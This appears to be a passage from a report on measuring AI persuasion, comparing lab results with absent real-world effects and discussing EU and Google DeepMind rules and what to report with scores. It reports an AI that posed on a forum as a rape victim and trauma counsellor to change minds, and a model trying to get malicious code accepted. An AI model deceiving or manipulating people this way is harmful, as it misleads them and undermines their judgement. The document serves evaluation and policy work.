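Even a test that predicts human experiments perfectly may not predict influence outside them. Effects in laboratory studies are large. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK, in which conversations with AI moved political attitudes by about 10 points out of 100 on average. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI persuaders beat elite debaters and professional canvassers, conclude that the remaining question is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

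Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that laboratory persuasion has not translated into persuasion in the world. If every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, he reasons, we should be able to see it working. His explanation is that AI can win an argument but can't make anyone listen to it.

Simon gives a similar explanation. Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot, while a campaign has to get their attention first, and shifting a view that someone already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and others that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the difference in cost between running a chatbot and paying a canvasser.

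In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability is between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, which use contrived settings.

Linch points out that experiments may understate what the models can do. In a test by OpenAI, contractors' ratings put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from ChangeMyView. Researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on the forum, and its accounts reached about the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles measure different outcomes, so the gap doesn't show how much the lies helped. But researchers who forbid such lies won't measure how persuasive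 a model is when it tells them.

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions real cases of people using AI to influence others, including fake job applicants linked to governments, influence campaigns in many languages and recruitment by extremist groups. In one of the institute's own tests, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute says such examples show the risks but not how effective AI influence is.

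The laboratory results are easier to reconcile with the lack of visible effects than this dispute suggests. Suppose a campaign achieves the lasting effect of 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their follow-up, but only one in a hundred of the people it contacts has the conversation. The average effect is then 0.019 points per person contacted. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting an effect that small would take about 28 million people in each group.

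The absence of a visible effect on elections is weak evidence against the laboratory results. It is better evidence that a campaign can't predict its effect by multiplying a laboratory effect by the size of the electorate. Opposing campaigns might also use AI and partly cancel each other out, which would leave election results almost unchanged even if individual voters were persuaded.

A charity could run a field experiment by randomly choosing which of its supporters to invite to talk to a chatbot, then comparing donations from everyone invited with donations from everyone not invited. Because the comparison includes people who ignored the invitation, the result would also reflect how hard it is to get people's attention. Repeating the experiment with several models could help show whether models with higher automated scores also bring in more donations.

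### Using scores to decide on a release

Developers and regulators already have to make decisions without such evidence. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks for which signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must prepare risk scenarios. The Code is voluntary, but it covers obligations under the AI Act. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the Commission's AI Office can enforce those obligations from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones.

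The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats model evaluations as an integral part of assessing risk. It says signatories will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with less advanced ones. The state of the art is hard to identify for persuasion because the available tests rank the strongest models so differently. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks as still in development.

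The centre recommends evaluating models in tiers and reserving the more rigorous and expensive tests for certain models. This would save a lot of money, but the cheap tests need to distinguish refusals from failed attempts to persuade. If a refusal scores zero, a very persuasive model that declines the task will look harmless and may never reach the next tier.

Whether that matters depends partly on who controls the model. GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every round of MakeMePay, but anyone can download it and try to train the refusals away. For an open model like this, how often it succeeds when it does try matters at least as much as how often it refuses. Developers can measure ability more directly by testing a version from before the final safety training, as OpenAI has done with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

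Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Version 3.1, published in April 2026, still includes this risk, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

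A ranking has no zero point, so it can't show whether a model fits this definition. Testing for "substantially" requires an effect size in real units, and testing for "high stakes" requires a situation that resembles the one of concern, such as a medical or financial decision. An automated score could contribute only after researchers calibrate it on people in a similar situation.

Google DeepMind (2026) took one sensible step by measuring, with human participants, how often a model attempts manipulation separately from how well the attempts work. It also calls its threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory, which seems fair given the evidence.

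### What to report with a score

Anyone who publishes a persuasion score could make it much easier to interpret by reporting:

- the task and the exact instructions, including whether they permitted deception;
- the versions of the models that acted as persuadee and judge, and the results with a different model in each role;
- the reliability of the score among the models under comparison, since a wider range of models will make it look higher;
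- how often the judge's verdict changes when the texts swap places, and how the texts differ in length;
- direct refusals, indirect refusals and success on the remaining attempts, as separate figures;
- the correlation with general capability, measured on the same models;
- agreement with people, corrected for chance, and what those people were asked;
- results from at least one other test of the same risk, especially if it disagrees;
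- any evidence from outside the laboratory, or a statement that there is none.
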